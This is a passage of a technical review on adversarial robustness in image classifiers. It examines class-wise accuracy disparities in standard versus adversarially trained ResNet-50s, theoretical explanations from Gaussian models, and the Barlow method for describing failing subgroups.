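Shah and colleagues conclude from the range that more robust models treat classes less equally. But their Gini coefficient falls from 0.454 in the least robust model to 0.299 in the most robust, which indicates more equal treatment. They describe the Gini coefficient as more informative than the range when there are more than two classes, and ImageNet has 1,000.

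The range is a poor measure here because every model scores almost zero on at least one class. This makes the range nearly equal to the best class's score, so it rises when that class improves, whatever happens to the other 998. The average difference, which uses all the classes, grows by about 28% from the least robust model to the most robust. But the mean score nearly doubles, so the difference shrinks relative to the mean. Whether robustness "widens disparity" among these models therefore depends on whether absolute or relative differences matter for the application.

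Sampling error makes even the rise in range uncertain. The range varies by only 0.105 across the five models. Shah and colleagues put the possible error in a range at about 0.35 with 50 images per class, and applying their formula to 1,000 classes at 95% confidence gives about 0.8. These are worst-case bounds and the actual error is probably much smaller, but they are too large to confirm a difference of 0.105. The two models clearly labelled as ResNet-50s also fit the trend badly, since they differ by almost six points in robust accuracy but have practically the same mean score and range.

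The score is also unreliable as a guarantee, because the formula uses only the network's confidence on the image it receives. An ordinary ResNet-50 is often correct and very confident, and a gap of 0.9 between its two highest probabilities would give a score of 1.13. Yet attacks less than half that size cut the standard model's accuracy to 3.35%. The guarantee holds only if something limits how quickly the probabilities change as the image changes. Adversarial training encourages such a limit but does not prove that one exists. The class scores are safer to read as a measure of how confidently each model recognises a class.

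The study does not report clean or robust error for individual classes. It also includes no standard model, so it cannot show what adversarial training changed.

### Hard classes and ambiguous labels

The scores do help identify some of the hardest classes. The class with the ImageNet code n04525038 has the lowest score in three of the five models, and n12057211 is the best class in all five. Shah and colleagues wrongly call these classes "viaduct" and "cattail". In ImageNet's class list, they are velvet and the yellow lady's slipper, an orchid. Viaduct has a different code, and cattail is not one of the 1,000 classes.

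The correction from viaduct to velvet makes the result much easier to understand. Velvet is a material, and a photograph of it usually shows a dress, a cushion or a sofa, for which ImageNet has other classes. A viaduct is a large structure with a distinctive shape, and it would be odd if three robust models had their lowest accuracy on it. The worst class for the *robustness* library's ResNet-50 is the maillot, a one-piece swimsuit, and ImageNet has a second class called "maillot, tank suit". For the Wide ResNet, the worst class is the sidewinder, one of many snake classes.

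A misclassified image scores 0, so a class score of 0.003 or less means that the model was wrong or barely right on nearly all of the class's clean images. These classes are therefore hard for the robust models even without an attack. The standard model probably does poorly on them too, since Benz and colleagues found similar profiles for standard and robust models, although they name no ImageNet classes in their discussion.

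One way labels can make a class hard is by being wrong. Meding and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6% of ImageNet's validation images, or 3,000, have label errors. Even if both ResNet-50s in the transfer-learning family failed on all of these images, they would make up a quarter of the standard model's errors and a sixth of the robust model's. Both models would share those errors, so wrong labels make the two class profiles look more alike and explain little of the robust model's extra error. Meding and colleagues also found that wrong labels accounted for only a small part of the images on which all their networks failed.

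Conversely, overlapping labels can create an apparent shift where none exists. For example, a test set might contain 100 photographs of similar swimsuits, 50 labelled "maillot" and 50 labelled "maillot, tank suit", with no visible difference between the two groups. A standard model that always answers "maillot" scores 100% on the first class and 0% on the second. If the robust model always answers "maillot, tank suit", the scores are reversed. Every answer has changed, but both models recognise all 100 swimsuits and have an overall accuracy of 50%.

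A true answer can also count as an error when a photograph shows several objects and the label names only one. For example, if the label is "desk" and there is a computer on the desk, a standard model that answers "desk" is marked correct and a robust model that names the computer is marked wrong. Meding and colleagues note that many ImageNet images need more than one label for this reason, and that some distinctions between classes seem arbitrary.

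A careful comparison would therefore report each class's accuracy twice, once with the original labels and once after merging near-duplicate classes and accepting any label that fits the image. If the two models' accuracies on a class differ greatly under the original labels but hardly at all under the corrected ones, the models differ more in which label they choose than in how well they recognise the object. Relabelling projects have produced multiple labels for ImageNet images, but no study seems to have used them to compare a standard and a robust ResNet-50 class by class.

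Adversarial attacks also often make the network confuse similar classes. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) sorts adversarial images by the group of classes they came from and records which wrong classes a ResNet-50 predicted. For photographs of wheeled vehicles, 64.7% of the wrong answers were other wheeled vehicles, although these make up only about 4% of the available wrong classes. For clothing, the figure was 39.1%, against about 5% of the available classes. Depending on the group, between 62% and 83% of the wrong answers were among the five classes that the network ranked highest. Attacks therefore often push an image into a class that the network already ranked highly, and an image is easier to attack when its class closely resembles another.

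People sometimes accept a network's answer for an adversarial image. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) tested a ResNet-101 on adversarial images from 20 classes and had five people judge each image. The network's error under attack was 92.04% by the original labels, but fell to 76.78% after the researchers took these judgements into account, so people found about a sixth of the measured errors acceptable. The network had no adversarial training, and the share could be quite different for a robust model, which an attacker can fool on far fewer images.

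## Why adversarial training costs some classes more than others

Benz and colleagues found larger accuracy differences between classes in the robust ResNet-50 than in the standard one, but comparing accuracies can't explain why. Most proposed explanations started with studies of CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes and where accuracy differs widely between them.

### The gap between cats and cars

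Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 twice, once on ordinary images and once with adversarial training at ℓ∞ *ε* = 8/255. After standard training, clean error averaged about 7%. After adversarial training, the classes were much further apart:

| | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, the worst class | 32.8% | 82.4% |
| Average of ten classes | 15.5% | 56.4% |
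| Car, the best class | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The difference in clean error explains only part of the difference in robust error between cats and cars. Subtracting clean error from robust error gives the share of images that the model misclassifies only when they are attacked, which is 49.6% for cats and 28.2% for cars. The attack therefore succeeds on about 74% of correctly classified cats but only 30% of correctly classified cars.

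Xu and colleagues call the differences between classes negligible under standard training. In points they were small, but the standard model's error on cats, 11.3%, was already six times its error on cars, 1.8%. Adversarial training left that ratio slightly lower. As in the ImageNet comparison, a general loss of accuracy could produce part of the wider gap. Suppose something divides the odds of a correct answer by 3.5 in every class, a factor chosen here to match the result for cars:

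| Clean error | Standard training | Uniform weakening | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 30.8% | 34.8% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 28.0% | 26.9% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.0% | 6.1% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 11.3% | 6.4% |

The last column comes from the paper's table, which gives a slightly higher figure for cats than its text does. Uniform weakening approximately predicts the results for cats, dogs and cars, so it could account for most of the difference between cats and cars. But ships lost far less accuracy than it predicts. Average error over all ten classes also rose less than it would have if the odds of error had increased by a factor of 3.5 in every class, so other classes must also have lost less accuracy than predicted. General weakness therefore doesn't fully explain the differences between classes, at least on CIFAR-10.

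### Two classes of unequal spread

Xu and colleagues also asked whether the wider gap is only a by-product of lower average accuracy, so they built a mathematical example in which average accuracy hardly changes.

Each image is a point in space and belongs to one of two equally common classes. Both classes follow normal (Gaussian) distributions, centred at (*η*, ..., *η*) and (−*η*, ..., −*η*), but one is more spread out. A linear classifier adds up a point's coordinates and compares the total with a cut-off. The best standard classifier puts the cut-off where the two classes are equally dense, and the spread-out class has the higher error.

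An ℓ∞ attacker can move every coordinate by *ε* towards the other class. Minimising robust error is therefore the same problem as before, but with both centres closer to zero, at *η* − *ε* and −(*η* − *ε*). This moves the cut-off towards the spread-out class.

For a numerical case, take the values that Xu and colleagues use for an illustration: two coordinates, centres at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), variances of 2 and 1, and *ε* = 0.5. Only the position along the line through the two centres matters. On that line, the centres are at *m* = 2.83 and −2.83, and the standard deviations are 1.41 and 1. With the cut-off at *t*, the clean errors are

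$$\text{spread-out class: }\Phi\left(\frac{t-m}{1.41}\right),\qquad \text{compact class: }\Phi(-m-t)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. The best standard cut-off is at *t* = −0.40 and the best robust one at *t* = −0.25.

| Clean error | Standard classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spread-out class | 1.12% | 1.48% |
| Compact class | 0.76% | 0.50% |
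| Average | 0.94% | 0.99% |
| Gap | 0.37 points | 0.98 points |

The gap more than doubles, while the average barely changes. This happens because the attack shifts every point by the same distance, 0.71, which is 0.71 standard deviations for the compact class but only 0.50 for the spread-out one. If the cut-off stayed at −0.40, the attack would raise the compact class's error to 4.3% and the spread-out class's to 3.7%. The robust classifier lowers the average of these two errors by moving the cut-off away from the compact class, which raises the spread-out class's error on ordinary images.

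The gap between classes can therefore widen without a general loss of accuracy. In this example the easy class improves, and Xu and colleagues prove that it always does under their assumptions. On CIFAR-10, however, error rose in all four classes in their table. Their theory describes how robustness can move errors from one class to another, but not the general rise in error that comes with robustness in real networks.

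### The cost of the constraint and the cost of imbalance

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023) give a reason for the general rise in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*. They also study a linear classifier on two Gaussian classes, but their classes have the same spread (covariance matrix Σ), and one class is *R* times as common as the other.

Write Δ for the difference between the two class centres. The best standard classifier weights the features by a vector *u* that solves Σ*u* = Δ. The best robust classifier uses a vector *v* that solves the same equation after subtracting from Δ what the attacker can cancel. Its clean error on each class is

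$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\langle v,\Delta\rangle}{2s}\pm\frac{\log R}{s}\right),\qquad s=\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma v}$$

with a plus sign for the rare class and a minus sign for the common one. The standard classifier's errors follow the same formula with *u* in place of *v*.

The term with Δ measures how well the classifier separates the classes. Since *u* is the best direction for ordinary images, any other direction separates the classes less well, which on its own raises error on both. Hu and colleagues call this the inherent effect of robustness. The term with log *R* corrects for how common each class is. Because *s* is smaller for the robust classifier, this correction is larger, which raises error on the rare class and lowers it on the common one. Intuitively, an attacker weakens the classifier's evidence, so the classifier should guess the common class more often.

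One of their examples has 52 features. Four are strong, with class averages of 1 and −1, and 48 are weak, with class averages of 0.5 and −0.5. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.75 can reverse the weak ones, so the robust classifier ignores them.

| Clean error | Standard classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Equal classes, either class | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 7.4 to 1, common class | 0.001% | 0.003% |
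| 7.4 to 1, rare class | 0.009% | 50% |

With equal classes, both get worse by exactly the same amount. With unequal ones, almost the whole cost falls on the rare class.

Hu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, though only with a single pair of groups. One group was cars and the other edible fruit, each made up of ten ImageNet classes. They shrank the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels, trained ResNet-18s to tell the two groups apart, and removed images from one group to create the imbalance. These are the clean accuracies at the largest ℓ2 budget, 4.8, averaged over five runs:

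| Ratio of groups | Standard: larger group | Standard: smaller group | Robust: larger group | Robust: smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 99% | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| 2 to 1 | 100% | 98% | 95% | 89% |
| 5 to 1 | 100% | 97% | 99% | 66% |
| 10 to 1 | 100% | 95% | 99% | 49% |

The pattern matches the theory well. Equal groups lost 5 or 6 points each, and the gap grew with the imbalance. The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether these figures belong to the ℓ2 budget or to an ℓ∞ budget of 0.09. At 10 to 1 this matters little, because the gap grew by 45 points under one norm and 50 under the other. Both budgets allow changes to each colour value more than five times as large as those used for the public ResNet-50s, so the size of these losses doesn't apply to those models.

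Classes can lose different amounts of accuracy even when they have the same number of training images. Hu and colleagues found this when they trained small networks on equal numbers of CIFAR-10 cats and dogs. In the most extreme setting, accuracy fell from 71% to 19% on one animal and rose from 74% to 85% on the other, leaving the network right barely more than half the time overall. They attribute the gap to cats being harder to learn, a kind of difference that Xu and colleagues' theory includes but their own does not.

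### Classes that look alike

Benz and colleagues offer a rival explanation. They conjecture that a class has low accuracy when another class shares many of its features. Their evidence is the confusion matrix, which counts how often the network labels images of one class as another. For a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, the matrix was highly symmetric, with about as many cats labelled "dog" as dogs labelled "cat". On CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of similar classes, most errors stayed within the group. For example, the network often confused one kind of person with another but almost never confused a person with a reptile.

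Confusion matrices for attacked images look much the same. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) presents them for six datasets, including ImageNet, and finds that attacks mostly cause images to be mistaken for similar classes. In a dataset of street numbers, 6 and 8 were often confused with each other, while in another dataset attacks almost never caused a dog to be classified as a truck. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) treats the confusion matrix of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 as a measure of distance between classes, with cats close to dogs, birds and deer and far from cars and trucks.

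This evidence is weaker than it looks, because misclassified images from a low-accuracy class would probably go to similar classes anyway. Symmetry is even a problem for the explanation. If the model mistakes cats for dogs as often as dogs for cats, their resemblance lowers both accuracies equally and can't explain why Xu and colleagues measured a robust error of 82.7% for cats and 66.4% for dogs. Confusion with other animals, or a difference in spread, would have to explain that gap.

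In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran a better test by changing the other classes that a class had to be distinguished from. They adversarially trained one network on cats and four other kinds of animal, and another on cats and four kinds of vehicle or other non-animal. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first network and the highest in the second. Because both networks used the same cat photographs, the variety of those photographs alone can't be what makes cats a hard class.

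Lee and colleagues also compared the ten CIFAR-10 classes in networks trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output under attack. Classes that were closer on average to the others had lower robust accuracy, but a class's spread had no apparent relation to its robust accuracy. This is evidence against Xu and colleagues' explanation, although ten classes are few, and the distances were measured in the same kind of network whose errors they were meant to explain.

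The two explanations look more compatible mathematically, because closeness between classes magnifies the effect of unequal spread. Lee and colleagues extend the example of two unequal Gaussian classes and prove that the gap in error grows as the classes move closer together. In the numerical case above, moving the centres to (1.5, 1.5) and (−1.5, −1.5) gives the standard classifier clean errors of 4.7% and 3.1%, and the robust classifier 6.0% and 2.0%. The robust classifier's gap is then 2.4 points wider than the standard classifier's, compared with 0.6 points wider before the move.

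When classes have equal spread, resemblance between them can explain why a class is hard, but not why adversarial training makes it harder on ordinary images. With three equally common classes of the same spread along a line, the middle class has the highest error because it can lose images on both sides. But the best cut-offs lie halfway between neighbouring centres with or without an attacker, so the robust classifier makes exactly the same clean errors as the standard one. For the middle class's clean error to rise, something else must change as well, such as the features that the network can use.

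### From two classes to a thousand

These theories describe much simpler settings than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Two classes share a single boundary, so one class gains whatever room the other loses. With 1,000 classes, a class may be more spread out than one neighbour and more compact than another, and the two-class result doesn't show which effect is larger. Hu and colleagues list the restriction to two classes as a limitation, because the regions that a classifier assigns to many classes have shapes that are hard to calculate exactly.

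Applying theories about linear classifiers to ResNet-50 is partly defensible, since the network's final layer is a linear classifier of the 2,048 features in the penultimate layer. But the attacker changes pixels, and the same pixel change may move those features much further for one class than for another. Adversarial training also changes the earlier layers, so the robust model computes different features from the standard model, whereas in the theories the features stay fixed and only their weights and the cut-off change.

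The assumption of Gaussian classes matters too. Hu and colleagues prove that for Cauchy distributions, where extreme values are common, robustness can leave the gap caused by imbalance unchanged or narrow it. They argue that their ImageNet groups are close to Gaussian because they found no outliers in either group. However, if they used the 10,000 training images of a group, the check could not have found any. A 64-by-64 image has 12,288 colour values. When there are fewer images than values, their rescaling puts every image at the same distance from the average, inside their threshold for an outlier. The accuracies in their experiment support the theory better than this check does.

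Class imbalance is the easiest explanation to set aside for the standard and robust ResNet-50s, because ImageNet has about the same number of training images in nearly every class, so log *R* is close to zero for most pairs. That leaves the inherent drop in accuracy in Hu and colleagues' theory, which is the same for both classes in a pair and so can't by itself create a gap between them.

### The same order or a new one

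Unequal spread predicts that adversarial training will widen the gap in error between classes without changing their order. The more spread-out class already has the higher error under standard training, and adversarial training raises it further. This fits the ImageNet comparison by Benz and colleagues. Imbalance between Gaussian classes leads to the same prediction, with the rare class having the higher error under both kinds of training. Resemblance between classes does too, as long as the same classes are hard to tell apart for both models.

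They may not. Two classes can be far apart in features that an attacker can overturn and close together in the rest. Hu and colleagues' formula shows what would follow. Here are two invented pairs of equally common classes, with strong and weak features of the same sizes as in their example:

| Clean error | Standard classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Pair that differs in 4 strong features | 2.3% | 2.3% |
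| Pair that differs in 2 strong and 48 weak features | 0.01% | 7.9% |

The pair with many weak features is much easier than the other pair for the standard classifier, but much harder for the robust one. On ImageNet, the pair with many weak features might be two breeds with nearly the same outline but different fur patterns, while the other might be two animals with different outlines. Adversarial training reduces accuracy equally for the two classes within each pair.

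One experiment suggests that such reversals are not typical. Benz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on a dataset with mainly robust features, which survive attacks, and another on a dataset with mainly non-robust ones. Accuracy differed between classes in both models, and they concluded that the robustness of the features had little influence on which classes did well. The similar ImageNet profiles of the standard and robust ResNet-50s are also evidence against a wholesale change of order, but a few dozen classes could still have fallen a long way.

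The confusion matrices of the two ResNet-50s could help find those classes. If lost features are the cause, the robust model should mislabel images from a class that drops sharply in the accuracy ranking mainly as one or two other classes that the standard model kept apart. If spread is the cause, the classes that lose the most accuracy should be those with the most varied photographs, and most of them should already have ranked near the bottom. The analysis would also need a standard model with the same accuracy as the robust one for comparison, because any weaker network is likely to confuse similar classes more often.

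## Comparing subgroups defined by visual features

A confusion matrix groups all photographs of a class together, so it can't show whether a model fails mainly on purses without a buckle, or on cats photographed indoors. Finding out requires dividing each class by visual features like these, which ImageNet's labels don't record. Singla and colleagues used a network to describe the images instead. They ran their method, Barlow, on both a standard and a robust ResNet-50.

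### How Barlow finds a failing subgroup

Barlow analyses one class at a time, in five steps.

1. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained at ℓ2 *ε* = 3 processes every image, and Barlow stores the 2,048 numbers in its penultimate layer as features of the image. This network is the feature extractor, and it describes the images whichever model is under study.
2. Barlow collects the images of one class, grouped either by true label or by the label that the model under study predicted.
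3. It marks each image as a failure or a success and keeps the 20 features that have the most mutual information with failure.
4. It fits a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about these features, to separate the failures from the successes. The tree has at most three levels, so that people can read it.
5. Each end point of the tree, called a leaf, is a subgroup of images. Barlow reports a leaf as a failure mode if its error rate exceeds the base error rate by a chosen margin and its error coverage exceeds a chosen minimum. Singla and colleagues set these thresholds at 10 percentage points and 20%.

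Mutual information measures how much a feature's value reduces the uncertainty about whether the model fails:

$$I(F;E)=H(E)-H(E\mid F)$$

Here *E* records failure or success, *F* is the feature, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A feature unrelated to failure has zero mutual information with *E*.

The standard model misclassifies 31% of the training images in the class "purse", for example. The tree splits the class once, on whether feature 1456 is below 0.3641. The images below that value have an error rate of 42% and account for 64% of the class's errors, so their leaf passes both thresholds.

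Singla and colleagues interpret a feature by looking at the images in which it is strongest, heatmaps of where it responds in each image, and versions of the images altered to strengthen it further. They call feature 1456 "buckle" because all three emphasise the buckle. Someone must then judge whether the feature is core or spurious. A buckle is part of a purse, so it is a core feature, although a model that fails without one gives it too much weight. The greenery around a monastery, another of their examples, is spurious because it is not part of the building.

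### How many classes have a failing subgroup

Singla and colleagues fitted trees for all 1,000 classes. In each tree they took the leaf with the highest product of error rate and error coverage, and checked whether it passed both thresholds. These are the shares of classes where it did:

| Grouping | Tree depth | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 1 | 59.6% | 97.7% |
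| True label | 3 | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| Predicted label | 1 | 21.1% | 78.7% |
| Predicted label | 3 | 64.9% | 80.4% |

Barlow finds a failing subgroup in far more classes for the robust model than for the standard one when each tree has a single question. This difference disappears with three levels of questions and grouping by true label. The share of classes with a failing subgroup also falls for the robust model, probably because only one leaf per tree counts. A three-level tree can divide the errors among eight leaves, and the best leaf must still contain more than 20% of them.

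Grouping by predicted label gives lower shares for both models. One likely reason is that images wrongly labelled "saluki" can come from many classes and have little in common, while the saluki images that a model misclassifies all show the same breed.

The fixed margin of 10 points is easier to pass when the base error rate is higher, so the single-question trees do not show on their own that the robust model's failures are more concentrated in describable subgroups. Suppose a feature splits a class in half and explains 5% of the variance in whether the model fails. With a base error rate of 10%, the worse half has an error rate of 16.7% and misses the threshold, but with a base error rate of 34%, it has an error rate of 44.6% and passes. A general rise in error could therefore produce more failing subgroups even if no feature had become a better predictor of failure.

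### Purses and tiger cats

Singla and colleagues list the details of 11 classes for each model and grouping. When images are grouped by true label, only purse and tiger cat appear in both models' lists. The lists don't include subgroup sizes, but a subgroup's share of the images is its error coverage times the base error rate, divided by its own error rate. For purses and the standard model, this is 0.6409 × 0.3085 / 0.4179, or 47%. The error rate on the remaining images can be calculated from the same figures.

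| | Feature that is weak in the subgroup | Base error rate | Share of images | Share of errors | Error in subgroup | Error on other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purse, standard | Buckle | 31% | 47% | 64% | 42% | 21% |
| Purse, robust | Strings | 73% | 39% | 50% | 93% | 60% |
| Tiger cat, standard | Face close-up | 50% | 25% | 45% | 88% | 37% |
| Tiger cat, robust | Green background | 77% | 84% | 95% | 88% | 23% |

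The most useful feature differs between the two models in both classes. Tiger cats look like a clear case of errors shifting to a different kind of image. The standard model does badly when the cat's face is not prominent, whereas the robust model does badly when there is no greenery behind the cat.

However, the two models could be failing on many of the same photographs, and their base error rates guarantee some overlap. The standard model fails on 50% of tiger cats and the robust model on 77%. These rates add up to 127%, so both models must fail on at least 27% of the photographs. The robust model therefore repeats at least 54% of the standard model's errors on tiger cats, and possibly all of them. For purses, the minimum is 12%.

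An invented example shows how the top feature can change even if the robust model repeats every error the standard model makes. Suppose that 75 of 100 tiger cats are shown in a close-up of the face, and that 16 of those 75 are also the only cats with a green background. The standard model fails on the 25 cats without a close-up, so its tree splits best on that feature. The robust model fails on the same 25 cats and 59 others, 84 in all. It gets only the 16 cats with green backgrounds right, so its tree splits best on the background.

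When a model misclassifies most of a class, the tree mainly describes the minority of images that the model gets right. In the real data, images with green backgrounds make up 16% of the tiger cat class but 56% of the tiger cat images that the robust model classifies correctly. The subgroup without a green background is most of the class, so calling it a failure mode doesn't help much in identifying which images the model gets wrong.

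The top feature can also change when two features predict failure almost equally well, because a small change in the errors can then swap their order. Two features can be this close because many of the 2,048 features overlap in what they respond to. For example, purses without a visible buckle may often lack visible strings too.

A better test would keep the subgroup fixed and change only the model. The same extractor describes the images for both models, so a researcher could measure the robust model's error on purses with a weak "buckle" feature, and the standard model's error on the subgroup defined by "strings". If the robust model's error is much higher on purses without a buckle than on other purses, it still has the standard model's weakness, even though that subgroup no longer ranks first. Singla and colleagues report only each model's own best subgroup.

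The labels may also explain the tiger cat result. A tiger cat is a striped domestic cat, and ImageNet has a separate class, "tabby", for cats that look much the same. If training photographs labelled "tiger cat" were taken outdoors more often than those labelled "tabby", a model could use greenery to choose between the two labels. In most of its failures, the robust model may then recognise the cat but label it "tabby".

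Two classes out of 1,000 are too few to settle the question, and Singla and colleagues chose which classes to show. The robust model's 11 classes all have base error rates of either 72–77% or about 34%, so they seem to come from the bottom and middle of its ranking. Purse and tiger cat are both in the high-error group, where a decision tree has few correctly classified images to learn from.

### Scoring how well a tree separates failures

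Singla and colleagues use the average leaf error rate (ALER), which avoids the fixed thresholds by including every leaf. ALER weights each leaf's error rate by its error coverage, so it is the expected error rate of the leaf containing a randomly chosen model error. They subtract the base error rate to see how much the tree adds.

This difference has a simple meaning. Let *b* be the base error rate, and let leaf *l* contain a share *w_l* of the images and have an error rate *r_l*. The leaf's error coverage is then *w_l r_l / b*, so

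$$\text{ALER}=\sum_l r_l\cdot\frac{w_l r_l}{b}=\frac{1}{b}\sum_l w_l r_l^2$$

The average of the squared error rates equals their variance plus the square of their average, *b*². Therefore

$$\text{ALER}-b=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(r)}{b}$$

where each leaf counts in proportion to its images. The score is zero if every leaf has the same error rate. It is highest if the model fails on every image in some leaves and on none in the others, which gives a variance of *b*(1 − *b*) and a score of 1 − *b*.

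The maximum therefore falls as the base error rate rises. This affects the comparison for purses and tiger cats:

| | Purse, standard | Purse, robust | Tiger cat, standard | Tiger cat, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALER minus base error rate | 3.5 points | 3.5 points | 9.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Highest possible score | 69 points | 27 points | 50 points | 23 points |
| Score as a share of the highest possible | 5% | 13% | 19% | 33% |

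By raw score, the tree separates failures equally well for both models on purses and better for the standard model on tiger cats. As a share of the maximum possible score, it does better for the robust model in both classes. This share is the variance of the leaf error rates divided by *b*(1 − *b*), or the fraction of the variance in failure that the tree explains, so it is the safer measure when base error rates differ.

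Singla and colleagues deal with the problem by comparing classes with similar base error rates. Across the 1,000 classes, the robust model still has higher scores, for both groupings and for trees of depth 1 and 3. Among the classes they list, the standard model on "pitcher" and the robust model on "cougar" have the same base error rate, 34.38%, but their scores are 10 and 22 points respectively. Each list that groups by true label contains five classes with base error rates between 30% and 40%, and the scores for these classes average 9 points for the standard model and 19 for the robust one.

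So a higher base error rate can't fully explain why the robust model's failures are easier to describe. But matching on base error rate means comparing different classes. An error rate of 34% is ordinary for the robust model, while the standard model's classes at that level are among its hardest. Some of those may be hard because their labels overlap, which no visual feature would explain. Weakening a standard model to the robust model's accuracy would allow a comparison on the same classes.

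### The robust extractor favours the robust model

The larger problem is that the features come from a robust network. When Barlow analyses the robust model, they apparently come from that same model. Its final layer computes the class scores from these 2,048 features alone, so the features and the true label together completely determine whether the model fails. The standard model computes its scores from different features, so for that model the robust features describe the photograph but not what the model used to classify it.

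In 43 of the 44 rules that Singla and colleagues list across both models and both groupings, the model fails more often when a feature is weak. The exception is the maillot swimsuit, which the standard model misses more often when there is water in the picture. For the robust model, such a rule can be close to circular. If the model's final layer raises the "cougar" score when the "cougar nose" feature is strong, the model will naturally miss more cougars when that feature is weak.

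Singla and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, the robust model's better scores are intuitive. They also see a practical benefit, since a model whose failures are easy to describe is easier to debug. That may be true, but it doesn't establish whether adversarial training concentrates errors in particular kinds of image.

They chose a robust extractor because people can make sense of its features. Klabunde and colleagues compare robust and standard networks using image inversion, which alters a photograph until the network's penultimate layer responds almost as it does to a target photograph from another class. With a standard network, the result still looks like the starting photograph, but with a robust one, recognisable parts of the target appear, such as the fins and texture of a fish.

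Singla and colleagues tried a standard extractor on the five classes where the standard model had the most failures, including tiger cat. They found its features much harder to interpret, but compared only the pictures and did not report how well each extractor's features separated the failures.

A fair comparison would analyze both the standard and the robust model with each of two feature extractors, one standard and one robust. The published results cover only the robust extractor, with which 59.6% of classes qualify for the standard model and 97.7% for the robust one. If a standard extractor reversed these figures, each model's failures would be easier to describe with features from the same kind of model. If the robust model had the higher share with both extractors, the choice of extractor could not explain the difference. The extractors should also come from different training runs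 than the models being compared, so that no model is described by its own penultimate layer.

Even a separately trained robust extractor might favour the robust model. Klabunde and colleagues tested networks on inverted images made with other networks of the same robustness. On both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, networks trained with a larger perturbation budget agreed more on these images. An inverted image mainly contains the features that one network uses, so robust networks appear to share more features with each other than standard networks do.

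The type of attack used in training may also matter. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 45 small networks on handwritten digits against three kinds of attack and measured how far each attack moved an image's internal representation. The networks that lost the least accuracy to their own kind of attack also had the representations that moved furthest at the larger attack budgets. This mismatch arises partly because the attack they faced was much weaker at the same nominal budget. Handwritten digits are also very different from ImageNet images, so the study is at most a reason to try an extractor trained at ℓ∞ alongside the ℓ2 one.

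An extractor unrelated to either model would be better still. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, tested how much the choice of extractor matters when searching for a subgroup on which a model fails. Their model was a ResNet-50 that predicts whether a person in a photograph has blond hair, and it was right on 76.4% of blond people overall. The search found a subgroup with 33.8% accuracy using CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, one with 29.3% using a CLIP network of a different design, and one with 32.8% using an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50. It therefore worked with all three extractors, although similar accuracies do not prove that it found the same people each time. Neither the extractors nor the model under study were adversarially trained.

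Labels made by people, such as those in ImageNet-X, do not depend on a feature extractor, so both models can be compared on the same properties. However, the labels cover only the properties that someone thought to record.

### How well people understand the features

Barlow is useful only if people can tell what a feature responds to. Singla and colleagues asked 312 crowd workers to describe 1,200 feature visualisations, nearly all of which were seen by five people. For more than 800 of them, the workers' average ratings for ease and confidence were above 3. Heatmaps were the most popular aid, and for fewer than 1% of the features, most workers found none of the aids useful.

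Workers could find a feature easy to describe and still disagree about what it was. For one such feature, for the class "scuba diver", their descriptions included "tube or human", "glowing faces" and "monkey-like". Names such as "strings" and "green background" are therefore the researchers' interpretations. A wrong name would not affect the numbers in the tables, but it would change the explanation of what the model needs to see.

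In a second study, 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft each spent an hour using Barlow on two groups of images. Ten could describe the features for both groups, and the other four could for only one. Some features were difficult because they combined two things, such as sky and wires. To reduce errors, participants most often proposed collecting more data. One wanted to check whether most tiger cats in the training set had green backgrounds and, if so, to add more varied photographs.

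The practitioners examined only the robust model, so we can't tell from their answers whether its failures are easier to understand than the standard model's. They also didn't carry out the repairs they proposed. Yu and colleagues tested this kind of repair on a model that did badly on blond men. Adding photographs of blond men to the training data raised accuracy on the worst group from 37.8% to 59.8%, while adding the same number of random photographs raised it only to 42.4%.

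### Training images and new images

Barlow's results describe errors on training images, which may differ from errors on new images. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by searching for subgroups in a validation set and measuring their error on a separate test set. This is difficult within a single ImageNet class because each class has few validation images. A class with a 30% error rate has about 390 errors among its 1,300 training images but only 15 among its 50 validation images, so a leaf could pass the 20% coverage threshold with four errors.

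Using training images could also distort the comparison between the two models. If the standard model has memorised more of its unusual training photographs than the robust model has, its error rate on some subgroups will be lower in the analysis than it would be on new photographs. The robust model would then wrongly appear to have weaknesses that the standard model lacks. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for the two ResNet-50s.

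Barlow also introduces error by choosing each subgroup and measuring its error rate on the same images. This matters little for a leaf that contains half the class, but qualifying leaves can be much smaller. With a base error rate of 30%, a leaf at both thresholds contains 15% of the images, or 195 of 1,300. A random group of that size would have an error rate at least 10 points too high about once in 2,000 tries. Barlow starts with 2,048 features, so chance alone could produce about one such group per class. The tree would often split on a stronger feature instead, but some of the weakest failure modes may be due to chance.

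A researcher could address these problems without retraining either model by fitting each tree on the training images and applying its rule, unchanged, to the class's 50 validation images. The result for one class would be too noisy to use, but the average over all 1,000 classes would use 50,000 images. That average would show how much of the extra error in the failing subgroups remains in new photographs, and whether more remains for one model than for the other.

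### Finding subgroups with vision-language models

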